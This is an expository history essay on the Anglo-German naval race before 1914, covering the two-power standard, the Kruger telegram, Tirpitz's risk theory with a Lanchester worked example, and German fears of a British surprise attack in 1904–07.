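# British naval supremacy and German perceptions before the First World War

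## What British supremacy at sea meant in the 1890s

The Anglo-German naval rivalry was a competition in warship building between Britain and the German Empire. It began in the late 1890s, when Germany set out to build a fleet of battleships, and ran until the two countries went to war in August 1914. Britain entered the period with naval supremacy, which meant it was strong enough at sea to defeat any likely enemy fleet and control who could use the sea routes in war. British ministers said this strength was defensive and did not threaten peaceful states. Many Germans thought a British government could use it to ruin their trade or stop their country's growth whenever it chose. Understanding how people could sincerely hold either view starts with the purpose of the ships.

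### The uses of sea power

Britain in the 1890s could not feed itself. According to *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023), a study of strategy in the naval race, the country held three to six months' supply of food at any given time. British factories ran on imported raw materials, and Britain accounted for about 40 percent of the world's trade by weight. British planners feared that if an enemy cut the sea routes, the loss of trade and food supplies would stop the economy, and the war effort with it, well before the population starved. Britain had no conscription, so its army could not make up for a defeat at sea, and the surest defence against invasion was to keep foreign troops from crossing the water. Lord George Hamilton, a former minister for the navy, told the House of Commons in December 1893 that command of the sea was "the source and mainspring of our national prosperity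 and existence" (Hansard).

The empire depended on the same ships. They hunted pirates and slave traders, and in 1882 a detachment of ironclads helped to put down a revolt in Egypt. This led to deeper British involvement in Africa.

In 1890 the American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan published a theory of sea power that helps explain what a dominant navy could do to other countries. Mahan argued that raiding an enemy's merchant ships one by one did little to decide a war, and that the decisive step was to defeat its battle fleet. The victor could then blockade the enemy's ports (within legal limits that governments disputed for decades), capture its merchant ships at leisure, and land troops in colonies that no relief force could reach. A navy could even strike first at a fleet in harbour, as the British had done at Copenhagen in 1807. Britain already kept the ships needed for all of this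 for its own protection, since the battleships that guarded the Channel against invasion could also be stationed off the mouth of the Elbe.

French naval writers of the *Jeune École*, or Young School, disagreed with the doctrine that Mahan made famous. They thought that a weaker navy could hurt Britain badly by using cruisers to attack its trade while avoiding its battleships. People in Germany read their work too, so a battle fleet was one of several kinds of navy that Germany could have chosen.

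### Capital ships and the two-power standard

Both countries measured naval strength in capital ships, which in the 1890s meant battleships, armoured steamers with the heaviest guns afloat. The battlecruiser, faster and more thinly armoured, came in the next decade. Hamilton told the Commons that "it is by big ships alone the command of the sea is decided". He also doubted that Britain, which built faster than anyone else, could finish any considerable number of them in less than three years. A government that fell behind could therefore not catch up during a crisis. Slow building also let rivals count one another's ships long before they went to sea, because a battleship spent years in the yard and a parliament had usually voted the money for it in public.

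Britain set the size of its fleet by the two-power standard, which held that the Royal Navy should at least equal the next two navies combined. Lord Salisbury's Conservative government adopted it in 1889, after a decade in which, by Skold's account, Britain had come close to falling behind France. Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies* records a promise by Hamilton, then First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister for the navy), that by 1894 the fleet would equal any two foreign navies in fighting power. The Naval Defence Act of 1889 was meant to fulfil this promise. The resolution behind it, in Hansard for 1 April 1889, authorised up to £21.5 million for new ships. The Consolidated Fund, the government's general account, was to provide £10 million over seven years, and Parliament's votes for the navy were to provide the rest over five.

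The length of the commitment was new. Hansard shows that in March 1888 the Board of Admiralty was still presenting a programme for the coming financial year. In Hansard's *Naval Defence Bill No 80*, a speaker defending the bill complained that under the old practice the plans came up again every year, perhaps before a new First Lord or a new Chancellor of the Exchequer. In *Naval Defence Bill No 186*, also in Hansard, an opponent protested that ministers had never explained their change of opinion.

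According to Military Strategy Magazine, historians agree that the act aimed to deter other countries from competing at all. If so, it worked poorly, judging by the figures Hamilton gave in his speech of December 1893. Hamilton, then in opposition, counted the battleships that each country would have under construction or would begin in the coming year. France had nine and Russia eight, totalling 196,000 tons, while Britain had three, totalling 42,000 tons. Hamilton was pressing for more ships, so he had reason to choose alarming figures, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer shook his head at them. But the planned French and Russian additions came from those countries' own naval estimates, and Hamilton invited the government to correct him.

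The quarrel was largely over whether to judge the fleets as they stood or as they would stand in three years. Hamilton granted that the existing British fleet of 46 battleships, including vessels nearly thirty years old, was equal to the French and Russian fleets together. But he feared for the end of 1896, by which time he expected France and Russia to have completed at least thirteen more. The Liberal prime minister, William Gladstone, had assured the House that there was not the slightest reason to worry about British supremacy, and the Chancellor had declared that the navy's superiority had never been so great. Politicians could thus agree on how many ships were afloat and still draw opposite conclusions, as German and British politicians later did about each other's fleets.

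The two-power standard was also loosely defined. Hamilton described it as equality with the next two navies, and Skold as superiority over them. Hamilton called it the "minimum standard of security", so it set no upper limit. In *Between Empire and Continent*, Rose draws on the naval historians Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert to treat the standard as a way to placate Parliament, while the Admiralty really sought superiority over all modern fleets through better and more mobile ships. That reading fits the years after 1900 better than the debates of 1889 and 1893, when ministers and critics took the two-power calculation seriously. On either reading, the rule gave foreign governments no assurance that Britain would stop building at a certain point.

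The British Cabinet, led by the prime minister, set policy and spending. The Admiralty, a board of politicians and naval officers under the First Lord, proposed which ships to build and directed the fleet. The Foreign Office handled relations with other states, and from 1895 to 1900 Salisbury was both prime minister and foreign secretary. The Commons voted the money and could bring the government down. With such a fleet, Salisbury saw little need for allies. In January 1896 he told Queen Victoria that isolation was less dangerous than "being dragged into wars which do not concern us".

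### Germany's place in the same seas

In these years the British were mainly concerned with the French and Russian navies, and gave little thought to Germany, which had been united only since 1871. The German fleet descended from the Prussian navy, founded in 1853, which Bellin (2023), in *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, describes as short of ships, officers, sailors and bases, with little change for decades. The navy stayed weak because Germany lay between France and Russia, and its planners feared a war on two fronts. Between 1875 and 1898 the army received on average more than 90 percent of the defence estimates. Two successive heads of the navy, Albrecht von Stosch and Leo von Caprivi, were army generals, and Caprivi never wore a naval uniform.

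German trade was growing fast. Ships arriving with cargo in German ports totalled an average of 6.4 million register tons (a unit of a ship's capacity) a year in 1876–80, according to the official table *Der Seeverkehr in den deutschen Hafenplätzen 1876 bis 1890*, and 14.8 million in 1894, according to the later table *Der Seeverkehr in den deutschen Häfen*. Ships sailing between Hamburg or Bremen and the oceans had to go through the English Channel or round the north of Scotland, and Britain lay beside both routes.

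Germany had colonies to lose as well. Otto von Bismarck, Chancellor until 1890, had claimed Cameroon, Togo and South-West Africa (now Namibia) in 1884, and part of East Africa in 1885. The colonies mostly lost money, and by 1889 Bismarck was trying to sell South-West Africa to the British. Other Germans valued colonies as marks of a great power, whatever they cost.

None of this made conflict with Britain certain. According to the memoirs of the British admiral Charles Beresford, cited by the military history website Weapons and Warfare, Bismarck called the British navy "the greatest factor for peace in Europe" in 1889. A British admiral is a doubtful witness to German opinion, but the remark fits Bismarck's policy of seeking safety in diplomacy and not antagonising Britain in Europe.

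Emperor Wilhelm II, who came to the throne in 1888 and parted with Bismarck two years later, was a grandson of Queen Victoria and claimed to have admired the Royal Navy's ships since childhood. Under the German constitution, the Emperor commanded the armed forces and appointed and dismissed the Chancellor, who ran the government. The Imperial Navy Office, a ministry under a state secretary, planned and financed the fleet. Admiral Alfred Tirpitz took charge of it in 1897. Weir (1982), in *The Origins of German Seapower*, examines how the office tried to control construction and the many private firms involved under him. The Reichstag, the elected parliament, could not remove a Chancellor, but the navy could not build anything without its approval.

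### The Kruger telegram

On 30 December 1895 Leander Starr Jameson of the British South Africa Company led about 600 armed men into the Transvaal, a republic of the Boers, settlers of Dutch descent in southern Africa. Gold had drawn thousands of British immigrants there, and Jameson counted on them to rise against the government of President Paul Kruger. Boer forces surrounded and captured the invaders within days. Salisbury's government condemned the raid.

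On 3 January 1896 Wilhelm II sent Kruger a telegram of congratulation, praising the Boers for restoring peace "without appealing to friendly powers for help" and for preserving their independence (translation in German History in Documents and Images, *The Krüger Telegram (1896)*). The mention of friendly powers hinted that help had been on offer, and the mention of independence contradicted Britain's claim to be the Transvaal's overlord. Three days earlier Germany had privately demanded that Britain recognise that independence, and it had a small force ready to land at Delagoa Bay, in Portuguese East Africa, and march inland to protect German property.

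Contemporaries blamed Emperor Wilhelm for the message. Longson (2014), in a thesis on British images of Germany, reports that diplomatic historians divide the responsibility between Wilhelm and the government, and that the foreign secretary, Adolf Marschall von Bieberstein, was closely involved. The Chancellor, Prince Hohenlohe, was accountable for the message, though he had not supported it. Longson finds no German plan to conquer the Transvaal, but a clear intention to gain influence there at Britain's expense.

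British audiences hissed the Emperor's name at public meetings, and music halls put on patriotic songs against Germany. The British press had reacted far more calmly less than a month earlier, when the American president, Grover Cleveland, threatened Britain over a boundary in Venezuela. Longson argues that the telegram fixed an image of Germany as a menace to the empire for the next decade. The historian Lothar Reinermann thinks the damage did not last, and points to the credit Wilhelm later won by staying neutral in Britain's war with the Boers.

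On 8 January the British government announced a "Flying Squadron" of two battleships and four cruisers, ready to go anywhere, and it later sent three cruisers to Delagoa Bay to shadow the three German ones nearby. The German government backed down. The Transvaal had no coast, and German soldiers could get there only by a sea voyage that the Royal Navy could stop. Skold, citing the historian Christopher Clark, writes that in 1897 the Foreign Office warned the German ambassador that interference in the Transvaal could mean war, and threatened a blockade and attacks on German shipping. British ministers saw this as defending an existing position in southern Africa, but the threat was to the German ports of Hamburg and Bremen.

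### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe, so both arm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the Royal Navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size threatened every country with a coast, a merchant marine or colonies. If Germany built battleships to protect itself, they endangered Britain, which depended on imported food, and gave it reason to build more. Sir Edward Grey, foreign secretary from 1905, did not think the two fleets posed the same threat. He told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory "could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis agreed that the German fleet was an instrument against Britain, but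 thought the British tended to forget that German trade and colonies were, in a phrase he quotes, "hostages for England to take".

Grey's argument was sound about invasion, but it would not have reassured a Hamburg shipowner. The history of the rivalry therefore bears on the general question of when people who live under a superior power can believe its claim to be defensive. Good intentions are not enough because, as Jervis points out, even sincere ministers cannot bind their successors, who inherit the ships. Jervis adds that a state which is safe because it is stronger than most others is in a position to exploit them, and may lose little if cooperation breaks down. Its weaker neighbours then have little leverage over its behaviour, and they are likely to seek some by arming.

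## Tirpitz's risk theory and the Navy Laws, 1896–1900

Alfred Tirpitz thought the Kruger telegram was a blunder because it provoked the world's strongest naval power when Germany had hardly any navy of its own. Over the next four years he worked out the risk theory as a remedy. According to this theory, a weaker German fleet could deter Britain if defeating it would leave Britain without its lead over other navies. Tirpitz never wrote the theory out in full, so historians have pieced it together from a private letter, notes for an audience with the Emperor, the printed explanations of two Navy Laws, and an internal draft of February 1900.

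### From the Transvaal to the first Navy Law

At the start of 1896 Tirpitz was a rear admiral who had recently been chief of staff in the High Command, which planned the navy's operations. There he had shaped Service Memorandum IX (1894), a statement of doctrine written with France and Russia in mind. Hobson (1996), in *The German School of Naval Thought and the Origins of the Tirpitz Plan*, highlights its main rule, that a fleet should take the offensive only if it was about a third stronger than the enemy, because the weaker side in a naval war was close to helpless.

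In a letter of 13 February 1896, *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, Tirpitz explained to the retired navy chief Albrecht von Stosch why the Transvaal affair had gone badly for Germany. He thought Britain had put up with the American threat over Venezuela partly because the United States would make an unpleasant opponent, while Germany was now suffering for its lack of a serious fleet. He argued that the German army impressed only countries within its reach, but overseas trade was bound to bring Germany into conflicts further away, where naval power was "the only politically versatile type of power there is".

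Tirpitz expected Germany to lose a war with Britain. The British would soon cut off the German cruisers overseas, which had no ports to run to. If the Royal Navy attacked carelessly, the Germans might beat it off once near Heligoland, but they could not survive a second attempt. If it attacked properly, it would seize Borkum, close the North Sea and the Baltic, take the colonies and destroy German trade, and without French help Germany would have to capitulate. He saw only one chance, which was to mobilise a few days faster than the British, enter the Thames with every available ship, capture merchant ships and shell parts of London in the hope of a quick settlement. He called this "an act of desperation". Yet he also told Stosch that once Germany had two or three modern squadrons, London would treat Germany with respect in all matters. He did not explain how a fleet of that size would bring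 about this change, and the risk theory was his later attempt to do so.

When Tirpitz took over the Imperial Navy Office in June 1897, it already had a building programme. Emperor Wilhelm II had ordered in April that the fleet should be half the size of the French and Russian fleets combined. Tirpitz directed the programme against Britain instead, and in his notes for an audience on 15 June, which Hobson quotes, he based it on "strengthening of our political power and importance against England". Germany could not wage a cruiser war without overseas bases, so the programme relied on battleships stationed between Heligoland and the Thames. A memorandum that Hobson dates to July added that a fleet built for the worst case, a war with Britain, would also serve against France and Russia.

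Hobson accepts this on numbers but not on geography. In a war with France and Russia, the German fleet would lie between its two enemies and could strike at each in turn. In a war with Britain, it would be behind the British Isles, which lie across its routes to the Atlantic.

The Reichstag passed the first Navy Law in 1898. According to Hurd's *The German Fleet* (1915), a hostile British account written during the war, the law provided for 19 battleships, 8 armoured coast-defence ships, 12 large cruisers and 30 small ones, to be completed within six years. The size of this fleet alarmed few people. According to the explanation attached to the bill, Germany could mobilise only seven efficient battleships, down from fourteen.

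The legal form mattered more. Earlier governments had also drawn up plans for ten or twelve years, but the Reichstag had bound itself only to the first annual instalment and had often cut the later ones. The new law fixed the number of ships, the date for completing them and the age at which the navy would replace each one. Opponents protested that the Reichstag was giving up its power of the purse. Tirpitz replied that shipyards and armour makers would not invest without steady orders, and he won. Rojek (2017), in *Die Ära Tirpitz 1897–1914*, stresses that Tirpitz made the bill look like an expert's plan, separate from the Emperor's well-known enthusiasm, by asking for whole squadrons where his predecessor had asked for single ships. The Emperor agreed to keep quiet for a while. In August 1897 he wrote to a friend that Tirpitz had set up a bureau supplying naval material to between 1,000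 and 1,500 newspapers and journals.

### The law of 1900 and its memorandum

Early in 1899 Tirpitz assured the Reichstag's budget committee that nobody in the government intended a new naval plan, but the government announced one before the end of the year. According to Rojek, Tirpitz already had the next bill well advanced and brought it forward because Wilhelm had publicly called for a strong fleet. The Boer War, which broke out that October, helped Tirpitz a great deal. British warships stopped the mail steamer *Bundesrat* and other German vessels off the African coast, and the German public was furious despite the British government's apology.

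The second Navy Law, published in June 1900, doubled the battle fleet to 38 battleships: four squadrons of eight, two flagships and four ships in reserve. The navy was to replace each battleship after 25 years. The Reichstag cut some of the cruisers meant for foreign stations but none of the battleships.

The office attached a memorandum, from which Hurd prints long extracts. It began with the consequences of defeat. According to the memorandum, a stronger enemy that had destroyed or confined the German fleet could blockade a few large ports and capture merchant ships at very little expense. It might even make a profit, since its own merchants would take over the German trade. One year of such a war would ruin Germany's sea trade. The 1898 fleet could not prevent this, because against a great naval power it could only wait in harbour for a chance to make a sortie.

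Tirpitz's office therefore asked, in a passage that Hurd quotes, for a fleet strong enough to make war with Germany a threat to the world standing of any opponent, however powerful at sea. The German fleet did not have to equal the enemy's, because a great naval power would not, as a rule, be able to concentrate all its ships against Germany. Even if it brought superior numbers and won, it would lose so many ships in the battle that it could no longer protect its position in the world. This passage of the memorandum did not name Britain, but no other country fitted the description.

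### Deterrence, alliances and colonial bargaining

Tirpitz expected three different things from the fleet, and he tended to run them together.

The printed memorandum describes deterrence by expected loss. Britain considers attacking Germany, estimates how many ships it would lose, weighs those losses against the threat from the French and Russian fleets, and decides not to attack. This works even if Germany would lose the battle, as long as the British believe that Germany would fight and that they would lose too many ships in winning.

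Tirpitz argued in his letter to Stosch that a fleet would make Germany more valuable as an ally. If France and Russia fell out with Britain, he wrote, German naval support would at present mean little to them, so they had little reason to offer anything for it. A calculating British government might even prefer Germany as an enemy to Germany as a neutral, because German shipping was a rich prize in war, while a neutral Germany would take British business. A real battle fleet would change these calculations and make Germany worth courting. But Tirpitz also noted that Britain could win over Russia with concessions in East Asia at Germany's expense. A fleet built against Britain gave the British another reason to do so.

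Leverage in colonial bargaining was the most ambitious of the three. In 1899 Tirpitz visited Wilhelm at his hunting lodge at Rominten to discuss the second law. According to Hobson, Tirpitz promised that once the fleet was complete, Britain would have lost any inclination to attack, both for general political reasons and from a businessman's point of view. Britain would then, he added, concede enough weight at sea for the Emperor to "carry out a great world policy". Tirpitz foresaw a world of four great powers, Russia, Britain, the United States and Germany, and Germany could reach two of its three rivals only by sea.

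The historian Paul Kennedy, whose work Hobson discusses, asked how the fleet was supposed to give Germany leverage in peacetime, and whether it was to cruise closer to Britain whenever the two countries disagreed about a colony. Kennedy could find no answer in Tirpitz's papers, and it is hard to supply one. Under the risk theory, the prospect of a battle would make Britain hesitate, but Germany would probably lose its fleet in that battle. A government under attack might credibly accept that loss, but it could hardly threaten to do so over a port in Africa. Even a fleet that deterred an attack might therefore have gained Germany nothing in negotiations.

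Hobson argues that Tirpitz worked with two ideas of sea power. When he considered war, he measured a fleet's strength relative to the enemy's. In his political writing, he held that every new battleship added to Germany's "political importance", whatever the British were building. If he believed this, the argument that a larger fleet would give Germany leverage over Britain would have seemed less empty to him than it does to a strategist.

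### The arithmetic of February 1900

The internal draft, titled "Securing Germany against an English Attack", came from the budget department of the Imperial Navy Office. An English version appears in German History in Documents and Images' *The “Risk Fleet”* (1900). The draft's author thought Britain was vulnerable in its sea trade and in its lack of a large army at home. Germany could not reach the trade, because Britain's lead in bases and overseas ships was too great. But if Germany could fight the British home fleet with some prospect of success, Britain would not attack, because it would risk losing that fleet and being open to invasion.

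In the printed memorandum that the Reichstag received, Britain would win the battle but be too weak afterwards, whereas in the draft Britain fears losing it. For Britain to fear defeat, the German fleet would have to be much stronger, or the British force in the battle much smaller.

The draft puts the German battle fleet at one third of the British under the law of 1898, and at two thirds after the new law. Ship counts give nearly the same result. Hurd counts 54 British battleships of all classes at about the time of the first law. Germany's 19 battleships under that law would be 35 percent of this number, and its 38 under the new law would be 70 percent. But these fractions compare a future German fleet with the British fleet of the day, so they hold only if the British total hardly grows while Germany builds.

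The draft answers this objection by pointing to the burden of replacement, which is heavier for a larger fleet. If battleships last 25 years, a navy of 90 has to begin between three and four a year to stay the same size, while a small, growing navy can count almost every new ship as an addition. This advantage is real, but it would last only until the German fleet reached its full size and also had to replace 4 percent of its ships a year. The argument also assumes some limit on how many ships Britain could build in total, which the draft does not establish.

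The figure given for Britain's replacement shipbuilding seems to be ten times too large. In the English version, Britain must build 11.5 million tons of replacements by 1920, nearly three times the whole German fleet under the Navy Law. That would put the German fleet of 1898 at about 3.8 million tons. Its 19 battleships, at the 11,150 tons Hurd gives for the newest class, and its 8 coast-defence ships, at about 3,500 tons each, come to only 240,000 tons, so its 42 cruisers would have had to average some 85,000 tons. The German text, in German History in Documents and Images' *Die „Risikoflotte“* (1900), also has "11½ Millionen", so the error comes from the manuscript or a later transcription of it. A figure of 1.15 million tons makes sense, because it implies a German fleet of somewhat under 400,000 tons, with cruisers averaging about 3,400.

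The draft's last argument concerned crews. Germany had conscription, while the British had what the author called notorious difficulty in finding men. Germany would keep about two thirds of its battle-fleet tonnage in commission, manned and training, and this would make up for the tonnage it lacked. The English version gives the British share as half of the German one, or a third, but the German text gives it as about half of the British tonnage. If the German fleet were two thirds the size of the British and kept two thirds of its tonnage in commission, its active tonnage would equal four ninths of the British total, so the British would still be slightly ahead with half of theirs in commission. The author nevertheless found a German preponderance in the appendix, which may have used more exact figures.

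### A worked example

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a formula for the winner's losses in a battle between unequal fleets. Nobody in Berlin had such a formula in 1900, but Lanchester's is useful here as a much simplified model.

Suppose all ships are alike, every ship can fire at any enemy, and the fleets fight until one is destroyed. Each side then loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemy ships still firing. A larger fleet both does more damage and spreads the damage it receives over more ships. Fighting strength therefore grows with the square of numbers, and the difference between the two squares stays constant throughout the battle. If *B* British ships defeat *G* German ones, the number of British survivors is the square root of *B*² − *G*².

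The naval historian Matthew Seligmann wrote in a 2016 post for the centenary of the Battle of Jutland that the Royal Navy would need at least 90 battleships to be certain of victory against 60 German ones. If a fleet's strength is proportional to the square of its number of ships, Britain would have about √(90² − 60²) ≈ 67 ships left after destroying all 60 German ships, a loss of about 23.

A third navy would then need more than 67 battleships to have an advantage over the British, which would make it larger than the German fleet had been. No such navy could exist if Britain had kept to the two-power standard, because with 90 British ships and 60 German ones, the next largest navy could have at most 30. Even two navies of 30 acting together would lose to the 67 surviving British ships, though only 30 of those would remain. If Britain can use its whole fleet, its losses are therefore serious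 but do not end its naval supremacy.

The result changes sharply if some of the 90 are far away or guarding against somebody else.

| British ships sent against 60 German ships | British ships surviving the battle | British ships left in all |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 67 | 67 |
| 75 | 45 | 60 |
| 60 | 0 | 30 |

If Britain can send only 60 battleships, the two fleets destroy each other and Britain has 30 left. Hurd's figures for about 1898 give France 29 and Russia 15, so together they would outnumber the remaining British ships. But if Britain recalls half of its 30 absent ships before the battle, it ends with 60. The memorandum presented scattered British ships and ruinous British losses as separate reasons for confidence, but in the model the losses are ruinous almost entirely because the ships are scattered.

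Lanchester's model also gives a rough test of the hope that training would make up for numbers. Against 60 British ships, a German fleet of 60 whose gunnery was 10 percent more effective would win with 18 ships left. Against 90, each German ship would have to be two and a quarter times as effective as a British one to draw. These results are not forecasts, because real admirals break off when they are losing and ships that survive need months in dock.

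Hobson finds a related difficulty in Tirpitz's own doctrine. Volker Berghahn, another historian of the fleet, had reconstructed Tirpitz's reasoning as saying that if an attacker needs a superiority of one third, a defender has a fair chance with an inferiority of one third. These ratios are different, because a fleet one third stronger than 60 ships has 80, while 60 ships are one third weaker than a fleet of 90. Under the 1894 rule, 80 British ships would already be enough to destroy a German fleet of 60 or confine it to port, and 90 would be more than enough.

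### What had to go right

The theory depended on several conditions, most of which the British controlled.

The risk theory depended on France and Russia remaining Britain's rivals, ready to exploit its losses in a war with Germany. This was a reasonable assumption in 1900, because Britain had quarrelled with both countries for decades and had aimed its two-power standard at them. But Tirpitz had foreseen in 1896 that Britain might settle with Russia, which German shipbuilding could not prevent. The ententes of 1904 with France and 1907 with Russia later ended both rivalries.

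The risk theory required British battleships to stay dispersed. Hurd quotes an Admiral von der Goltz, formerly a senior figure on the naval staff, who argued in 1900 that Britain would recall most of its foreign squadrons in a war but would need time, and that a well-prepared German fleet might enjoy "a momentary superiority" at home. His argument supports a quick German attack more than passive deterrence, and it fails if the ships come home before the war. Whether they could come home depended largely on France and Russia, because their fleets kept the best British ships in the Mediterranean. A single diplomatic change could therefore undo both this condition and the theory's other one, that a rival power would threaten the British ships that survived a battle with Germany.

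Tirpitz's plan also depended on Britain being unable to outbuild Germany or to man the ships it built. Seligmann writes that Tirpitz thought 90 battleships were beyond Britain's means and its supply of sailors, and that the building race after 1906 proved him wrong on both counts. Even in 1900 this view was optimistic, because Britain built warships quickly and, since it relied on imported food, was likely to spend more than Germany to avoid a naval defeat.

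The weakest condition on paper was that the British would come and fight near the German coast. Tirpitz's fleet was to wait in the North Sea, supported by short-range torpedo boats, and his calculation of losses assumed a battle. But the British could cut off German trade without one by closing the Channel and the passage north of Scotland, hundreds of miles from Heligoland. Leo von Caprivi had raised this danger while he was Chancellor. Tirpitz raised it himself in the notes for his audience of June 1897, writing that a waiting German fleet would not stop France from cutting off two thirds to three quarters of German imports in the Channel and north of Britain. He added that this was not his business. The British could do the same, and the 1900 memorandum listed the Channel and the waters off northern Scotland among the places where enemy cruisers could stop German shipping.

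Vice-Admiral Karl Galster retired in 1907 and then attacked the naval programme in pamphlets. In a 1909 letter quoted by Rojek, Galster denied that the battle fleet was vital to Germany, since it could not protect sea trade in an emergency. He also feared that after so much propaganda an admiral would feel obliged to seek a battle whether or not winning it would help.

Finally, Germany had to get through the danger zone, the years in which its fleet was large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it. Tirpitz (1919) used the term himself, as "Gefahrenzone", in a chapter heading of his memoirs, *Erinnerungen*. The zone was long, because the 1900 draft compared the two fleets as they would stand in 1920. If the British took the theory seriously, they had the strongest reason to act early, while they would lose little in a war. In *England and the German Fleet*, an extract from the same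 memoirs, Tirpitz (1920) placed the worst of the danger in 1904–05, when, in his view, war posed no risk for Britain.

To pass through the danger zone quietly, Germany needed tactful diplomacy and modest language for some twenty years. Hobson doubts that the Emperor or Bernhard von Bülow, Chancellor from 1900, ever understood how much restraint the plan demanded of them. Germany could hardly conceal the plan either, since it had published the number of ships in the Navy Laws and the reason for them in the memorandum of 1900.

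### Public defence and private aims

Tirpitz publicly justified the fleet as defensive. He said the 1898 fleet was for coastal defence and sorties, and the 1900 fleet was to secure "peace with honour" for German trade and colonies. But in August 1897, before the Reichstag had seen the first bill, he privately told Wilhelm that the fleet it provided would not be enough for a world policy. At Rominten he presented the larger fleet as the means to such a policy. In a marginal note from November 1899, quoted by Rojek, he wrote that Germany had to concentrate its whole strength on "the battle fleet against England".

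That note concerned Curt von Maltzahn, who taught at the naval academy and planned a book arguing that cruiser warfare should supplement the battle fleet. Tirpitz persuaded the Emperor to forbid publication, and a second order required all naval officers to submit their writings on the navy to Tirpitz's press bureau. Rojek considers Maltzahn a critic of the whole idea of a single decisive battle, but Hobson thinks he believed in an eventual battle fleet against Britain as firmly as Tirpitz did and merely wanted to build cruisers first. Members of the Reichstag voted on the second law without hearing a serving officer question its assumptions.

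Tirpitz, however, seems to have sincerely wanted safety from Britain, though largely for what Germany could then do overseas. The internal draft of February 1900, like the public case, described the fleet as protection against a British attack and a means of securing peace. The public memorandum also revealed some of the larger ambition, since it described the cruisers on foreign stations as gathering fruits that the home fleet had "permitted to ripen". British readers had good reason to worry about Germany's overseas aims even if they believed that Tirpitz wanted safety.

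Historians disagree more sharply about how large a fleet Tirpitz ultimately meant to build. Kennedy thought he probably aimed to overtake the Royal Navy, because the plan would make military sense only if he did. Berghahn argued that Tirpitz meant to hold the British to a ratio of three to two and then quietly tilt the balance through better ships and training. There is evidence for a larger goal. In November 1903 the office's budget department considered asking for a third double squadron, which in favourable conditions would have made the fleet equal to the British one in the North Sea by 1915. Tirpitz preferred to expand gradually. Two years later he wrote that a defensive fleet might one day grow into an "offensive fleet", but that it would be irresponsible to proclaim such a goal. He believed that even announcing a fleet of 50 to 60 battleships would drive Britain to a preventive strike.

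Hobson gives more weight to the signs that Tirpitz believed in the risk fleet as such. Tirpitz had earlier insisted on three German capital ships to every four British, and as late as 1911 he maintained that two to three would provide a good defensive chance. Both ratios fall short of parity. Hobson also doubts that Tirpitz was naive enough to expect Britain to do nothing while Germany assembled the world's largest fleet across the North Sea. An inferior fleet made political sense but failed by the navy's own doctrine, which called for a superior fleet that was politically hopeless. Hobson concludes that nobody can now determine the exact mix of defensive and offensive thinking in Tirpitz's mind.

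Even with a fleet equal to Britain's, Germany would still have been at a geographical disadvantage. The sociologist Max Weber had supported the first Navy Law, but in January 1919 he cited the positions of Liverpool and Hamburg and judged that even a fleet of that size could not have blockaded Britain. He thought a fleet the size of the French navy would have been enough to defend Germany.

The papers these historians disagree about were secret before 1914. British ministers had to judge German aims from the published laws and the ships under construction, and for many years a fleet meant to stop at two thirds of British strength would have looked exactly like one meant to reach equality.

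## German fears of attack and isolation, 1902–1907

Tirpitz believed that Germany would have to pass through a "danger zone" before its fleet was strong enough to deter an attack, and between 1904 and 1907 many Germans thought the danger had arrived. They feared a "Copenhagen", a surprise British attack on their fleet in harbour in peacetime. They also feared that Britain was winning over the countries around Germany, leaving it to face an attack alone.

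### The precedent of 1807

In the summer of 1807 Denmark was neutral in the war between Britain and Napoleon and had a strong fleet. The British government feared that Napoleon would take the ships and demanded that the Danes hand them over. When they refused, a British force landed, bombarded Copenhagen for several days in September and sailed home with the Danish warships.

A century after the British attack on Copenhagen in 1807, Germany also had a growing fleet within easy reach of Britain, and public discussion of the German navy repeatedly returned to the attack. In October 1905 Baron Greindl, the Belgian minister in Berlin, reported an "insurmountable mistrust of England". Many Germans, he wrote, believed that Britain was either looking for allies for an attack or trying to start a continental war from which it would stay out and profit. He shared their view that the British had always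 destroyed foreign navies that grew to a certain size, first the Dutch, then the French and finally the Danish. In a later letter he blamed Nelson for the 1807 attack, though Nelson had died two years before it. Nelson had fought at Copenhagen in 1801, and British writers also confused the two attacks.

Greindl's letters appear in the German Foreign Office's *European Politics During the Decade Before the War* (1915), a selection from archives that German forces found in occupied Brussels. The editors wanted to blame Britain for the war. The letters are poor evidence of British aims, but better evidence of what a neutral diplomat heard in Berlin and came to believe. A German defence of the navy in Scientific American's *Der Tag* (1916) conceded that Germans had known English history so well that they were "perhaps a bit inclined to over-value its lesson".

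### The alarms of 1904–1907

Admiral Sir John Fisher became First Sea Lord, the professional head of the Royal Navy, in October 1904. Before the end of the year the Admiralty announced that it was bringing more of its battleships home. It enlarged the fleet in the Channel and based another at Gibraltar, from which it could reinforce either the Channel or the Mediterranean.

Historians dispute whether Fisher had Germany chiefly in mind. Arthur Marder, whose account was standard for decades, thought he did. Ruddock Mackay, and later Sumida and Lambert, replied that the new stations suited a war with France and Russia at least as well, since the scheme did not concentrate on the North Sea. In a minute on the scheme in November 1904, the First Lord, Lord Selborne, worried that Germany might "throw her weight against us in the middle of a still undecided war" with France and Russia, which suggests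 that the Admiralty was thinking of all three countries.

War between Britain and Russia seemed close in October 1904. Russia had been fighting Japan, Britain's ally, since February. On the night of 21 October, the Russian Baltic Fleet, bound for the Far East, fired on fishing boats from Hull at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Fisher told his wife that Emperor Wilhelm II was "scheming all he knows to produce war between us and Russia".

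Part of the British press then turned on Germany, although no German ship had fired on anyone. Arnold White wrote in the *Sunday Sun* that Britain had not had such a chance in fifty years to destroy the naval power of Russia and Germany. The *Army and Navy Gazette* reminded readers that Britain had previously "had to wipe out of existence a fleet" that might be used against it. In *Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908* (*War in History*, 2015), Dunley points out that the journalists leading the campaign had close links to Fisher, but he finds no direct proof that Fisher prompted them.

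On Christmas Eve Chancellor Bülow told the British ambassador, Sir Frank Lascelles, that the press attacks and the reorganised fleet had convinced many Germans that Britain meant to attack. The next day he wrote privately to Friedrich von Holstein, a leading figure in German foreign policy, that the Emperor and "responsible naval and military authorities" had believed it too, so his remark to Lascelles was probably more than a diplomatic complaint.

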